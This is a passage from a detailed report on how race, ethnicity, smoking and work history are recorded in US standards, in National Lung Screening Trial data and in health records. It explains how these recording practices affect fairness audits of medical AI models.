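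OMB based the merged race and ethnicity question mainly on a 2015 test in 1.2 million homes, with about 75,000 follow-up interviews. Far fewer Hispanic respondents chose "Some Other Race" when given the merged question. Critics worried that it would hide people who are both Black and Latino. In UT Austin News' *Census Bureau's Proposal Threatens Integrity of Race and Ethnicity Data* (2023), a former Census Bureau analyst cites a 2016 study in which Afro-Puerto Ricans were less likely to tick "Black" on a merged question.

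The 2015 test found no significant difference in the estimated number of Afro-Latinos between the merged question and separate questions, and the estimate was slightly higher when the merged question included detailed checkboxes and write-in space. The test is better evidence on national totals than OMB's own interviews because it was much larger. But in those interviews, about half the Afro-Latino participants ticked only "Hispanic or Latino", although they had also chosen Black when they signed up. An audit could lose such patients from its Black group even if the national total stayed the same.

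### Delays, and a proposal to stop asking

OMB originally gave agencies until March 2029 to change their existing forms. In September 2025, it moved that deadline to September 28, 2029 and gave agencies until March 2026 to submit plans for the change. In March 2026, OMB announced that it had postponed the deadline for the plans to March 28, 2027. The 2024 version officially remained in effect, but Alabama Public Radio (2025) reported that comments by OMB official Mark Calabria were the first public confirmation that the administration might not use the new categories.

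The Census Bureau (2024) had been preparing to use the merged question in the 2030 census and in the American Community Survey, a large yearly household survey. In May 2026 it decided to keep the 1997 standards for the survey, as Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Quietly Scraps Plan for Improved Data Collection* (2026) reported. The bureau cited the latest extension for agencies' plans, according to Michigan Public's *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census* (2026). The extension did not require the bureau to wait, and some agencies had already changed their surveys, so federal surveys from the same year can now use different categories.

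In September 2026 the bureau proposed a rule that would bar questions about race and ethnicity from the 2030 census. Every census since 1790 has covered race in some form. The American Community Survey could still ask about race, and the rule would not apply to the forms that clinical trials use.

The Census Bureau's *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026) argues that the count "should be colorblind" because, under the Constitution, the census exists to divide seats in the House of Representatives among the states, and race is immaterial to that purpose. Contreras (2026) reports in *Fight over race questions intensifies ahead of 2030 Census deadline* that the bureau also has practical reasons: more people might complete a shorter form, and government records could supply some of the missing information.

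Some allies of the administration object to the categories themselves. The Center for Renewing America, a think tank founded by OMB's current director, Russell Vought, argues that officials need official racial categories to set racial targets or defend racially drawn voting districts, and that finer categories create more grievances and more race-based programmes. Project 2025, a policy agenda from the conservative Heritage Foundation, called for a thorough review of the changes over concerns that the new data would favour progressive causes.

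Opponents of the proposed rule answer that the census has uses besides dividing seats. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2026) argues that the government needs the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act and other civil rights laws. MALDEF (2026), a Latino civil rights organisation, says it relies on census figures to investigate and win voting rights cases. *The Public Health Cost of Eliminating Race and Ethnicity Data*, from the Federation of American Scientists, warns that changes to the census often spread to other federal forms. If health surveys dropped race too, the country could no longer measure which racial groups fall ill and die at higher rates. The spread to health surveys is a prediction, since the health datasets still include race.

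Civil rights advocates also object to the use of records, which they told Contreras would let the government, rather than the person, determine someone's race. The bureau has not explained how it would produce detailed counts without asking people. An old record might contain the person's own answer, a relative's answer or a clerk's guess, and even the person's own answer can go out of date.

The campaign group Hands Off Our Census (2026) counted 149,928 public comments by the November 2 deadline. Most opposed the rule, according to The Census Project's *Mayors, Businesses, Bishops, and Six Former Census Directors* (2026), although 45 House Republicans wrote in support. The comments aren't a poll, and many people may have objected to another part of the rule, which would exclude noncitizens without green cards from the count used to divide House seats. The Census Bureau must send Congress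 its list of topics by April 1, 2027, and the exact questions a year later.

### What trials have to record

For trials that the NIH funds, the main obligation comes from the NIH Revitalization Act of 1993, which requires the NIH to include women and members of minority groups in clinical research. Researchers must also design large late-stage trials so that they can test whether a treatment affects these groups differently. Researchers report enrolment by sex, race and ethnicity. At least until early 2025, the NIH's reporting tables used the 1997 categories, with ethnicity separate from race and an extra row for people of more than one race.

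The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates drugs and medical devices. Its regulations require a company applying to sell a new drug to break down the trial results by sex, age and race. The agency's 2016 guidance recommends asking the two questions from the 1997 federal standards, ethnicity first and then race, but companies do not have to follow it.

A 2022 law requires companies to submit diversity action plans, which set enrolment goals by race, ethnicity, sex and age, for many late-stage drug trials and some device studies. The FDA published draft guidance on these plans in June 2024, removed it from its website in January 2025 and restored it the following month under a court order. Under the law, companies only have to submit plans after the FDA issues final guidance, and in early 2025 the guidance was still a draft.

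These rules affect what an auditor finds in a dataset, but they don't ensure that each group is large enough to analyse. A trial can report every participant's race correctly and still include only a few Black participants with cancer.

### England and Wales, and France

The census in England and Wales asks one question about "ethnic group". In 2021 it offered 19 boxes under five headings: Asian, Black, Mixed, White and Other. People choose one box, so a man with a White mother and a Black Caribbean father ticks the box for that mixture, whereas an American would tick two. A woman with Lebanese parents could choose "Arab", under "Other", but a man with Mexican parents would have to write in an answer.

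Even a label that both countries use can describe different people. In England and Wales, about three quarters of people in the Asian group have Indian, Pakistani or Bangladeshi backgrounds, while the American group has much larger shares of people with Chinese, Filipino, Vietnamese and Korean backgrounds. If a model performed worse for Asian patients in Birmingham than in San Francisco, the different mix of backgrounds could be the reason.

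The French census does not ask about race or ethnicity. French data protection law generally prohibits processing data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, with exceptions such as explicit consent. In 2007 the Constitutional Council ruled that studies of diversity could use objective facts such as birthplace but could not be based on ethnic or racial origin. Supporters of this approach argue that official categories would strengthen the divisions they describe.

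A French auditor with ordinary hospital records could compare patients born in Algeria with patients born in France. That comparison would group a Black woman born in Paris to parents from Guadeloupe, a French island in the Caribbean, with white patients born in France, because she and her parents are all French by birthplace and nationality. If a model missed more cancers among Black patients, French hospitals could use it for years without being able to detect the problem from their records.

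### Comparing datasets from different years

Changes in how race is recorded can look like changes in the population. The number of Americans recorded with two or more races rose from 9 million in 2010 to 33.8 million in 2020, or from 2.9% to 10.2% of the population. According to Contreras, the Census Bureau attributes a substantial part of the increase to better question design, coding and processing.

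The shift was even larger among Hispanic people. Between 2010 and 2021, the share recorded as White fell from 64% to 16%, and the share recorded as multiracial rose from 4% to 44%, according to the health policy organisation KFF. The 1997 categories applied throughout, so two datasets that follow the same version of the directive can still define their groups differently in practice.

A new version of the categories can also change an audit's result when the model and its errors stay the same. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 lung cancer patients who count as White under the 1997 categories. Of these, 150 are Hispanic, 50 have Middle Eastern origins and 800 are neither. The model detects cancer in 78 of the Hispanic patients, 30 of the Middle Eastern patients and 576 of the others. Its sensitivity for White patients is therefore 684 out of 1,000, or 68.4%. If its sensitivity for Black patients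 is 60%, the gap is 8.4 percentage points.

The hospital then adopts the 2024 form. If each Hispanic or Middle Eastern patient ticks only the box for that group, the White group shrinks to 800 patients and its sensitivity rises to 72%. The gap between Black and White patients grows to 12 points, although each patient's score is unchanged. An auditor comparing the two years might conclude that the model had become less fair.

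When the categories change, statisticians try to make the old and new data comparable by bridging. They ask a sample of people both versions of the question, calculate how answers on one correspond to answers on the other, and use those proportions to adjust the totals. Bridging can estimate how many patients recorded as White in 2004 would have ticked "Middle Eastern or North African" on a later form, but it cannot identify them. An auditor needs to know which patients they were to calculate the model's sensitivity for that group.

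Converting new data into the old categories is easier for some patients than for others. An auditor can move people who ticked only "Middle Eastern or North African" back into the White group, as the 1997 definition requires. But a patient who ticked only "Hispanic or Latino" on the 2024 form has given no answer to the old question about race. The auditor can leave that patient out or guess their race, and either choice can change the measured gap between groups.

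## How the National Lung Screening Trial recorded race, smoking and work

The National Lung Screening Trial combined two studies that used different forms. Ten screening centres ran the larger one, the Lung Screening Study (LSS), which enrolled 34,614 people, about 65% of the total. The American College of Radiology Imaging Network (ACRIN), a research group that runs trials of medical imaging, enrolled the rest. The National Cancer Institute's *Manual of Operations and Procedures* (2012), which covers the LSS, sets out a plan for both studies to collect outcomes in the same way so that researchers could pool them. But the institute's *NLST Dataset Forms* lists different forms in the two studies for smoking history and for demographics, which include race.

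An auditor sees only a file with one row per participant, not these forms. The National Cancer Institute's *NLST Participant* (2022) is the file's data dictionary, which lists each variable and its possible values. One variable records which of the two studies each person joined, so an auditor can check whether a gap appears in both.

Both studies first asked about eligibility criteria, such as age and smoking, and then gave longer questionnaires to those who qualified, according to the National Cancer Institute's *Questionnaires*. In the LSS, staff asked the eligibility questions by telephone, and participants then answered questions about race, work and past illnesses on paper. A spouse could fill in the paper form instead, and staff could help or read the questions aloud. The form asked who was completing it, but the background variables in the released file do not include the answer.

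Sex was recorded differently from race. LSS staff were instructed to record it during the telephone interview without asking, unless they could not tell. Sex in the LSS therefore mostly reflects staff judgements, usually based on a participant's voice. Mistakes are probably rare, but the audit's firmest finding, Sybil's gap between women and men, depends partly on these judgements.

### Race

The paper form, the National Cancer Institute's *Medical History Questionnaire for Participants* (2012), had a yes-or-no question about Hispanic or Latino origin, followed by the question "Which of these groups describe you?" The second question had the five race boxes from the 1997 federal standards, with an instruction to check all that applied. It had no box for "other" or for declining to answer, and no space to write an answer.

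Race and previous cancer were the only items on the form that staff had to pursue if a participant left them blank. This rule probably kept missing answers rare, but it also put pressure on people who did not fit the categories. A Mexican American man who skipped the race question because he saw himself in none of the five groups could expect staff to ask him again.

The released file stores the answers as these codes:

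| Code | Race | Hispanic origin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | White | Hispanic or Latino |
| 2 | Black or African-American | Neither Hispanic nor Latino |
| 3 | Asian | not used |
| 4 | American Indian or Alaskan Native | not used |
| 5 | Native Hawaiian or Other Pacific Islander | not used |
| 6 | More than one race | not used |
| 7 | Refused to answer | Refused to answer |
| 95 | No form, and none expected | No form, and none expected |
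| 96 | No response | not used |
| 98 | Form submitted, answer left blank | Form submitted, answer left blank |
| 99 | Unknown or declined to answer | Unknown or declined to answer |

Participants could tick one or more of five race boxes, which allows 31 different answers. The released variable keeps the five single-box answers and merges the other 26 into "More than one race". A woman who ticked "Black or African-American" and "White" therefore has the same code as one who ticked "Asian" and "Native Hawaiian or Other Pacific Islander".

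The Black group in the lung cancer audit therefore contains only people who ticked "Black or African-American" and no other box. Some auditors would prefer to include people who also ticked another box, but they cannot do so with this file because code 6 does not show which boxes a person chose.

The trial recorded Hispanic origin as a separate variable, so an auditor could split the White participants into Hispanic and non-Hispanic groups, though the lung cancer audit did not do this.

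The codes for missing answers overlap. A refusal could be coded as 7 or 99, and a blank as 96 or 98, perhaps because the two studies used different codes and nobody reconciled them. Code 99 also covers people who did not know what to answer, so it is impossible to tell from the file exactly how many participants refused.

### Smoking

Both studies calculated pack-years with the same formula:

pack-years = total years smoked × cigarettes per day ÷ 20

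LSS and ACRIN obtained the total years of smoking differently. LSS staff took a current smoker's age, or the age at which a former smoker had last quit, and subtracted the age at which the person began to smoke and any breaks from smoking of a year or more. They rounded the pack-years to one decimal place and turned away anyone below 30.0. ACRIN participants reported the total years themselves.

Suppose a 60-year-old man began smoking at 18 and still smokes 15 cigarettes a day, but once gave up for three years. The LSS calculation gives 60 − 18 − 3 = 39 years and 39 × 15 ÷ 20 = 29.25 pack-years, below the required 30, so he cannot join. If ACRIN asks him how many years he has smoked in total and he says 40, the result is 30 pack-years and he qualifies.

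The two methods can also disagree in the opposite direction. Suppose the man never stopped smoking for a whole year, but repeatedly quit for a few months at a time, for a total of three years. The LSS doesn't subtract these short breaks, so he has 42 years of smoking and 31.5 pack-years, and he can join. If he subtracts the breaks before answering ACRIN's question, he reports 39 years and has too few pack-years to join. His inclusion in the data could therefore depend on which study's centre was nearer to his home.

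An auditor can partly check the arithmetic because the file includes age, starting age, quitting age and total years of smoking. For the man with the single long break, an LSS row would show an age of 60, a starting age of 18 and 39 years of smoking, so subtraction would recover the three-year break. In an ACRIN row, the same subtraction would mix real breaks with rounding and memory errors.

The figure for cigarettes per day is harder to check. LSS staff asked how many the person usually smoked and reminded them to give an average for the whole period. Few people can easily average forty years of changing habits. A woman who smoked 40 a day for ten years and then 10 a day for thirty has 35 pack-years. The correct answer is 17.5, but if she answers 10, the number she smoked for most of those years, the formula gives 20 pack-years and staff turn her away.

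Some ineligible people joined the trial anyway. *Randomization to Screening for Prostate, Lung, Colorectal and Ovarian Cancers*, which used the trial's data to study thyroid cancer, excluded 204 of them, including 36 described as never smokers. The data dictionary has a single code for non-smokers and people who had quit more than 15 years earlier, so some of the 36 may have smoked heavily for decades. None of the 204 was excluded for having too few pack-years. That suggests staff applied the formula correctly, but it cannot show whether participants gave them the right numbers.

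The released file has less detail on cigar and pipe smoking than the form. LSS participants who had regularly smoked cigars or a pipe wrote down how many years they had done so and how much they smoked in a typical month. The file records only whether they had smoked each, so a man who smoked one cigar a month for a year has the same value as one who smoked five a day for thirty years.

### Work

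The questionnaire asked whether the participant had ever spent at least 12 months working in any of 14 fields:

- mining, metal and stone: coal mines, hard rock mines, foundries and steel mills, welding, sandblasting
- farming and food: farms, mills for grain, flour or animal feed, bakeries, butchering and meat packing
- manufacturing: chemicals and plastics, cotton and jute
- other work: painting, fire fighting, work with asbestos

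Anyone who answered no skipped the rest of the section. For each industry on the list, the others gave their total years of work and said whether they usually wore a mask or other lung protection. Unpaid work on a family farm or in a family business counted, but volunteering for a charity or similar organisation did not, so a volunteer firefighter with twenty years of service would probably have had to answer no.

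Under the 12-month minimum, short, heavy exposure counts as no exposure. Sandblasting can fill the air with silica dust, which causes lung cancer, but a man who did it for eleven months gives the same answer as one who has always worked in an office.

The list omits many other risky jobs. A lorry driver who breathed diesel exhaust for thirty years and a bricklayer who cut bricks for as long would both answer no to every item. The form also did not ask for dates, so five years in a foundry in the 1950s look the same as five years in the 1990s, when employers often controlled dust better.

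The trial also did not ask how heavy the exposure was or which substances were involved. A painter who brushed garden fences and one who sprayed cars in a closed workshop have identical work histories if they did the job for equally long. The medical questions help a little, since they included whether a doctor had ever diagnosed asbestosis or silicosis, lung diseases caused by asbestos and silica dust. A yes is good evidence of heavy exposure, but a no is weak evidence against it because many exposed workers never develop either disease.

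The LSS questionnaire offered only yes and no for mask use, but the released file also allows "Sometimes" for every industry except baking. The extra option probably came from ACRIN, which used its own forms. If so, a welder who wore a mask on half his working days could answer "Sometimes" in ACRIN but had to choose yes or no in the LSS. An analyst comparing the two studies might then find fewer unprotected welders in ACRIN only because its participants had a third option.

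### One participant, from form to data

An invented man who joined the LSS at 61 has a Black mother and a White father. He began smoking at 17, smoked 30 cigarettes a day for ten years, stopped for three, then smoked 10 a day for another 31. His jobs were sandblasting, spray-painting cars and driving a diesel lorry.

| His history | On the LSS forms | In the released data |
|---|---|---|
| One Black and one White parent | Ticks "Black or African-American" and "White" | More than one race |
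| 30 cigarettes a day for 10 years, then 10 a day for 31 | Began at 17, 15 a day, 3 years without smoking | 15 a day, 41 years, 30.8 pack-years |
| Two cigars a month for 5 years | 5 years, 2 a month | Cigars: yes |
| 11 months of sandblasting | Sandblasting: no | Sandblasting: no |
| 8 years of spray-painting, with a mask on some days | Painting: yes, 8 years, mask: no | Painting: yes, 8 years, mask: no |
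| 20 years of driving a diesel lorry | Nothing | Nothing |

His pack-years are nearly right. The true figure is 30.5, and the error comes from rounding his average of 14.9 cigarettes a day to 15. But the total doesn't show that he smoked about half of his cigarettes in his first ten years as a smoker.

The trial once had records of the boxes he ticked and the number of cigars he smoked, so a new release could in principle restore them. That release may have to rely on electronic records, because under the model consent form centres would keep study materials for at least ten years after the trial and then destroy them. No release can add his sandblasting or lorry driving, because he had no way to report them.

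A man with a very different life could have the same recorded values. His parents are Japanese and Native Hawaiian, and he has smoked a steady 15 cigarettes a day since he was 17, apart from a three-year break. He also smoked one cigar a month for a year. He painted houses outdoors for eight years without a mask, then took an office job. An auditor who adjusted for race, smoking and work would treat the two men as identical, although only one breathed silica, spray paint and diesel exhaust. The lung cancer audit would leave both men out of its racial comparison.

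### The Johns Hopkins trial

An older screening trial at Johns Hopkins University asked about work in a different way. In the 1970s and 1980s, its researchers tested whether examining coughed-up cells under a microscope, in addition to yearly chest X-rays, would reduce lung cancer deaths, and found that it did not. The National Cancer Institute's *Person Data Dictionary* (2024) describes the trial's data, which cover only men and code race as White, Black or Other.

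The data record exposure to arsenic, asbestos, chromium, nickel, iron oxide, chloromethyl ether (an industrial chemical) and radioactive materials, but do not list industries. For radioactive materials, they also give the type of contact, such as uranium mining or radon. For the other substances, they give only yes, no or "not given", without years or amounts.

If a man had welded stainless steel for 25 years, the National Lung Screening Trial would record how long he welded but not his exposure to the chromium and nickel in the fumes. The Johns Hopkins data could include his exposure to both metals, but not how long it lasted. A chrome plater could also report his exposure at Johns Hopkins, but the National Lung Screening Trial's list has no entry for plating.

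Asking about substances works only if people know what they breathed. Most workers can name their trade, but a welder may not know which metals were in the fumes. A list of industries is easier to answer but gives less information about the cause of any harm. An auditor could not use either dataset to study chromium exposure among Asian participants, because the newer one does not record chromium and the older one puts Asian men under "Other".

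### Who took part

*Baseline characteristics of participants in the randomized national lung screening trial* (2010) uses a Census Bureau survey of tobacco use to compare the people who enrolled with Americans who met the same age and smoking criteria.

| | Trial participants | Eligible Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 59% | 59% |
| Under 65 | 73% | 65% |
| Current smokers | 48% | 57% |
| College degree or higher | 32% | 14% |
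| Median pack-years | 48 | 47 |

The trial's participants closely matched the eligible population on sex and total smoking, but were more than twice as likely to have a college degree. Recruitment may explain part of this difference, because the LSS centres relied mainly on mass mailings, which people had to read and answer. Screening was free, but participants or their insurers had to pay for any further tests, which may have discouraged people without insurance.

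Race is harder to compare. Only about 3% of the scans in the lung cancer audit came from Black participants, but the audit used a selection of the trial's scans. *Clinical Validation of a Cell-Free DNA Fragmentome Assay*, a study of a blood test for lung cancer, allows a rough comparison of the trial's participants with people now eligible for screening. Its researchers compared both their own participants and the trial's with figures from a 2015 national health survey. They judged their own group generally more representative "on all fronts", with an especially close racial and ethnic match.

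This implies that the trial represented the eligible population less well by race, though the researchers had an interest in presenting their own study favorably. The trial's entry rules were narrower than today's, so some of the mismatch would exist even if every eligible person had been equally likely to volunteer.

A shortage of Black participants makes the audit's figures for them imprecise but does not by itself bias those figures, whereas unrepresentative volunteers can. The trial's participants as a whole had more education than eligible people who did not enrol, and all three models raised more false alarms among less educated people. If the trial's Black participants were also more educated than those who did not enrol, the audit may understate false alarms among Black patients in an ordinary clinic. Recruiting more volunteers in the same way would narrow the confidence intervals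 but would not correct any such bias.

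## How often recorded race disagrees with what people say of themselves

The National Lung Screening Trial got most of its race data from forms that participants filled in themselves. Hospitals are often less careful, and a registration clerk may ask the patient, keep an old answer or guess. The clerk's entry goes into the electronic health record, which supplies the data for many other audits of medical AI. Researchers check these records by asking patients their race and comparing their answers with what the hospital has on file.

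Klinger, Carlini and colleagues (2015), in *Accuracy of race, ethnicity, and language preference in an electronic health record*, compared recorded race with survey answers for 569 patients at 13 primary care clinics, all of them smokers in a trial of help with quitting. In the survey, 27.0% of the patients called themselves African American, but only 20.4% had that label in their records. According to rates cited by Hudson, van Staden and colleagues (2026) in *Knowledge Architecture for Race and Ethnic Group Defining in Learning Health Systems*, these records identified 70.9% of Black patients as Black and 98.8% of the others as not Black.

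Across all 569 patients, these rates mean the clinics correctly labelled about 109 of the 154 patients who called themselves Black, and wrongly labelled about 5 of the other 415 as Black. The label's predictive value, the share of people recorded in a group who place themselves in it, was therefore about 96% (109 of 114). An auditor using these records would have a Black group that included almost nobody by mistake but missed three in ten Black patients. Some of the missing patients may have chosen more than one group, since 41% of the African American patients also identified with another.

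### Results by group

Freed, Bogan and colleagues (2024), in *Error Rates in Race and Ethnicity Designation Across Large Pediatric Health Systems*, surveyed the parents of 4,333 children at the three largest children's health systems in Michigan. Each system's form listed the same race options as its records, and parents could choose as many as they liked. The systems had 6, 17 and 49 options. The records matched the parents' answers on every choice for between 41% and 78% of children.

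Requiring an exact match is stricter than most audits need. If a parent chose "Jamaican" and the record had "Black", that counted as a mismatch. Freed and colleagues then gave each child a single race, counting a child whose parent chose both Black and White as Black, and merged the options into five or six broad groups. Agreement rose to between 79% and 88%, which is closer to what an auditor comparing broad groups would see.

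Cowden, Drake and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy of Race and Ethnicity Data in the Pediatric Electronic Health Record*, interviewed the caregivers of 561 children in Kansas City in person. They asked whether the child was Hispanic, how caregivers would describe the child's race in their own words, and whether they would use any other words for the child's heritage, background or ancestry. The health records agreed with the answers for about three quarters of the children.

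Three larger comparisons cover adults:

- Sohn, Zhang and colleagues (2006), in *Transition to the new race/ethnicity data collection standards*, studied 988,277 veterans. Staff had recorded their race by observation up to 2002, and the veterans reported it themselves in 2004.
- Reid, Obure and colleagues (2023), in *Race and Ethnicity Misclassification in Hospital Discharge Data*, compared hospital records of 727,079 births in Florida with what the mothers reported for the birth certificates.
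- McAdam, Richard and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Accuracy of Administratively Recorded Race/Ethnicity in the Military Health System*, compared the US military's medical data with a questionnaire from a COVID-19 study of 6,009 service members, retirees and relatives.

The table shows what share of the people who placed themselves (or their child) in a group had the same group in the record.

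| Study | Black | White | Hispanic | American Indian or Alaska Native |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klinger and colleagues, clinics | 71% | not given | 84% | not given |
| Freed and colleagues, three systems | 71–91% | 77–96% | 33–81% | 0–32% (with Pacific Islanders) |
| Cowden and colleagues, children | 91% | 80% | 92% | too few |
| Sohn and colleagues, veterans | 94% | 98% | 86% | 32% |
| Reid and colleagues, mothers | 92% | 91% | 81% | 28% |
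| McAdam and colleagues, serving and retired | 90% | 93% | 80% | 62% |
| McAdam and colleagues, relatives | 55% | 35% | 13% | not given |

Patients recorded as Black usually identify themselves as Black. This was true of 97% or 98% of them in the Michigan systems, 96% in Florida and 94% among veterans. The share of self-identified Black patients who are not recorded as Black varies much more between these sources.

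A single hospital's error rate can also be far from the state or national average. In the middle half of the Florida hospitals, between 58% and 86% of Hispanic mothers were listed as Hispanic in the records, and between 88% and 95% of Black mothers were listed as Black. An auditor therefore cannot apply a published error rate to a hospital without knowing how that hospital collects data on race.

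### American Indian and multiracial patients

Records are least accurate for American Indian and Alaska Native people. Staff had recorded 58% of the American Indian veterans as White. In Florida, hospitals had recorded 30% of American Indian mothers as Asian or Pacific Islander, slightly more than the share they had recorded correctly. Only a quarter of the women recorded as American Indian called themselves American Indian. As a result, the rate of life-threatening complications in childbirth among American Indian mothers was 79% higher when calculated from hospital records than from birth certificates.

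The American Indian label has a low predictive value because the group is small. Among the veterans, staff wrongly recorded only 937 of about 730,000 White people as American Indian, roughly one in 800. But they correctly recorded just 1,100 American Indians, so those 937 errors made up two fifths of the people recorded as American Indian.

Researchers often look for such errors by linking records to those of the Indian Health Service, the federal agency that provides care to American Indians and Alaska Natives. In the review *Assessment of Racial Misclassification Among American Indian and Alaska Native Identity*, 82% of the articles on cancer data used links to records from this agency or tribal clinics. This method misses people who never use those clinics, and most American Indians live in cities or away from reservations. *Racial Misclassification of American Indian and Alaska Native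 People* describes the problem in a Minnesota county with no Indian Health Service clinic or hospital, where researchers studying smoking among Indigenous people had to determine race from several sources.

When a multiracial patient's record is wrong, it usually lists only one of their races. In Kansas City, 27% of families reported more than one racial or ethnic identity for their child, but only 12% of the records listed more than one. The records identified 98% of the children whose only identity was Black, but 55% of those who were Black and something else. Families reported an American Indian identity for 42 children, always alongside another identity, but the hospital had recorded it for only six. Part of this difference comes from the survey, which asked about ancestry as well as race. A parent may mention a Cherokee great-grandmother when a researcher asks about heritage, but not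 when a clerk asks for the child's race.

Two smaller studies found even more disagreement. Gutman, Lion and colleagues (2023), in *Gaps in the Identification of Child Race and Ethnicity*, asked parents in a Florida emergency department, "What is your child's race and ethnicity?" and let them choose several answers. The record was wrong for 27% of the 206 children and for all 17 multiracial children. Proumen, Connolly and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the accuracy of electronic health record gender identity and REaL data*, surveyed 117 patients at a New York hospital. The recorded race was wrong for 13%, including every multiracial patient. Both hospitals' software allowed several races, so the lack of a suitable option does not explain these errors.

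### How the errors arise

Cowden and colleagues report that registration staff at their hospital sometimes assumed a family's race because asking was uncomfortable. Such guesses are fairly accurate for Black and White people but poor for many others. In a US health survey cited in *Use of race, ethnicity, and ancestry data in health research*, observers recorded the same race as the respondent for 96% of Black and 98% of White respondents, but for only 35% of Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders.

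A child's race is harder to guess because staff may go by the parent's appearance. In the Florida emergency department, the record was wrong for 79% of children whose race or ethnicity differed from their parent's, compared with 18% of other children. Parents don't always give the answer their child would. Of 96 teenagers in Kansas City who named their own race or ethnicity, 18 had a caregiver who answered differently, though often only by using a broader or more precise term, such as adding "Hispanic" to "Mexican". When several caregivers were present, they disagreed about only 2 of 132 children.

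Other errors come from the design of the form. For 16 of the Hispanic children in the emergency department, or half of them, parents chose no race besides Hispanic. The hospital's software required a race, and staff had entered "Other race" for 11 of these children, "White" for four and both for the other child. In Kansas City, the "Ethnicity" field covered only Hispanic origin, while the "Nationality" field was meant for ethnic background. Staff found the names confusing and did not always ask the nationality question, which was optional.

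A suitable category doesn't help if staff don't use it. One of the Michigan systems had a "Middle Eastern or North African" option, but its staff had recorded 33 of 51 Middle Eastern children as White.

A correctly recorded race can also change as data move between computer systems. American recruits may tick several races when they join the military. A central personnel database then recodes their answers, and the medical data that McAdam and colleagues examined hold only one race per person. Among service members and retirees who told the researchers they were White and Black, 41% were recorded in the medical data as Black, 32% as Other and 15% as White. An audit comparing Black and White patients could therefore count one such person as Black and another as White.

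Finally, people change their answers, so a record can go out of date. Hudson and colleagues cite a study by Agadjanian of five surveys that asked American adults their race twice, several years apart. About 4% of people who had first called themselves White changed their answer, as did about 4% of Black, 12% of Asian and 20% of Hispanic respondents. Of those who had first reported mixed race, 52% changed their answer.

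### Wrong, missing and late values

The share of patients whose race a record fails to identify combines wrong values and missing ones. In the Michigan system with the lowest figure for Black children, the record failed to identify 77 of 265 as Black. It had no race for 22 of them, "Other" for 38 and a different race for 17, of whom 16 were recorded as White. An audit comparing Black and White patients would leave out the 60 with no race or "Other" and count the 16 in the wrong group.

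In American primary care records, race or ethnicity is missing more often than it conflicts with what patients report. Ouyang, Limburg and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the impact of discordant and missing demographic information on population health*, linked the health records of 5.86 million patients to their answers in censuses and Census Bureau surveys. Race or ethnicity was missing from the health records of 19.3% of patients and conflicted with the survey or census answer for 8.0%, or about one in ten of those with a recorded value. Conflicts were least common for White, Black and Asian patients and most common for American Indian, Pacific Islander and multiracial patients. Correcting both problems changed the estimated rate of type 2 diabetes among Pacific Islanders by 24%.

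Many race values can be missing even when the recorded ones are mostly accurate. The military's medical data had no race for about 63% of relatives, because their enrolment form does not ask for it. When a relative was labelled "Black", the label was right 89% of the time, but almost half of the Black relatives had no label or the wrong one. Those with a correct label might also be unusual, since some had a recorded race only because they had once served in the military or worked for it. An auditor who checked only the recorded labels would miss both problems.

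Gosciak, Balagopalan and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied?*, measured delays in reporting race to a national registry for 5.3 million adults at more than 1,000 primary care practices. Ouyang and colleagues used the same registry, so the two studies aren't independent. Gosciak, Balagopalan and colleagues counted a delay when a patient's race reached the registry after the earliest date it could have, based on when the patient's date of birth arrived and when the practice began reporting race. They found a delay for 73% of patients, and for more than half it was at least 60 days. They excluded about 900,000 other patients who never had a usable race recorded.

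The delays did not mainly affect the groups with the most errors. White patients made up 81% of those with a delay and 77% of those without, while Hispanic patients made up 10% and 14%. Race data arrived fastest for American Indians and Pacific Islanders. Patients with delays were also older, visited more often and had higher rates of all six conditions and procedures the researchers examined.

Gosciak and colleagues could not identify the causes of the delays. Patients' reluctance to answer probably explains little, because White patients made up about the same share of those who first declined to answer or had an unknown race as they did of the rest of the data. Delays varied widely between brands of record software. Some of the delay may also occur after the patient answers, since the dates show when the information reached the registry, not when the clinic collected it, but an auditor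 who has only the registry lacks the information until then either way.

The researchers examined how the delays affect comparisons between groups, using data on 1.8 million patients from the first quarter of 2018. At the end of that quarter, 59% of them had a recorded race, and three years later nearly all did. An analyst working at the end of the quarter would have underestimated the share of patients who had an HbA1c test, a blood test for diabetes, by 5.3 percentage points for both White and Black patients. Because the two errors were almost the same size, the gap between the groups would have been off by less than 0.1 points.

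In other comparisons, the errors did not cancel. The early figure for heart tracings was 5.0 points too low for Asian and Pacific Islander patients but only 1.1 points too low for American Indians, so the gap between them was off by almost 4 points. In Arkansas, early data showed almost no gap in high blood pressure between Hispanic patients and Asian and Pacific Islander patients, but the complete data showed a gap of more than 5 points. For single practices, 13% of the estimates were off by more than 10 points. Estimating the missing races from patients' names and addresses significantly improved the estimates of the gaps for only three of the six health measures.

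These were rates of illness and testing, not a model's errors, but a hospital that checks a cancer model every quarter could have the same problem. If race data arrive late for its sickest patients, the early checks will leave out many of the people with cancer, and estimates of sensitivity will be less precise.

### How far this applies to trials

Most of these problems are smaller when researchers ask people directly. In the military study, only 5 of 715 relatives left the questionnaire's race question blank and 10 preferred not to answer, although the medical data had no race for most of the relatives. In the larger part of the National Lung Screening Trial, participants answered on paper and staff had to follow up on blanks, so guesses by clerks and missing answers should be uncommon. Late values don't matter there because the trial has ended.

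Magaña López, Bevans and colleagues (2016), in *Discrepancies in Race and Ethnicity Documentation*, compared the race and ethnicity that 280 people in two studies gave researchers with their records at the National Institutes of Health's hospital. The researchers had asked, "Which one or more of the following would you say is your race?" Among people who weren't Hispanic, the totals hardly differed, with 84 calling themselves White and the hospital recording 86 as White. Among Hispanic participants, 55 called themselves White, but the hospital had recorded only 7 as White and most of the rest as "other" or unknown.

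The National Lung Screening Trial's form had no "other" box, so some of its White participants are probably Hispanic people whom a hospital would have left out of its White group. If an auditor compares the trial with a hospital, a model could seem to perform differently for White patients partly because the two groups contain different people.

Even when a trial asks people their race directly, some may later answer differently. If 4% of the trial's Black participants would now do so, that would affect about one of the 28 cancer scans behind the lung cancer audit's figure for Black participants. The sampling error from having only 28 scans is far larger. Changed answers could be a serious problem for multiracial participants, whom the audit left out, even in a well-run trial. A trial that copies race from hospital records instead of asking also copies all the errors in those records.

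### Whether self-report is the right standard

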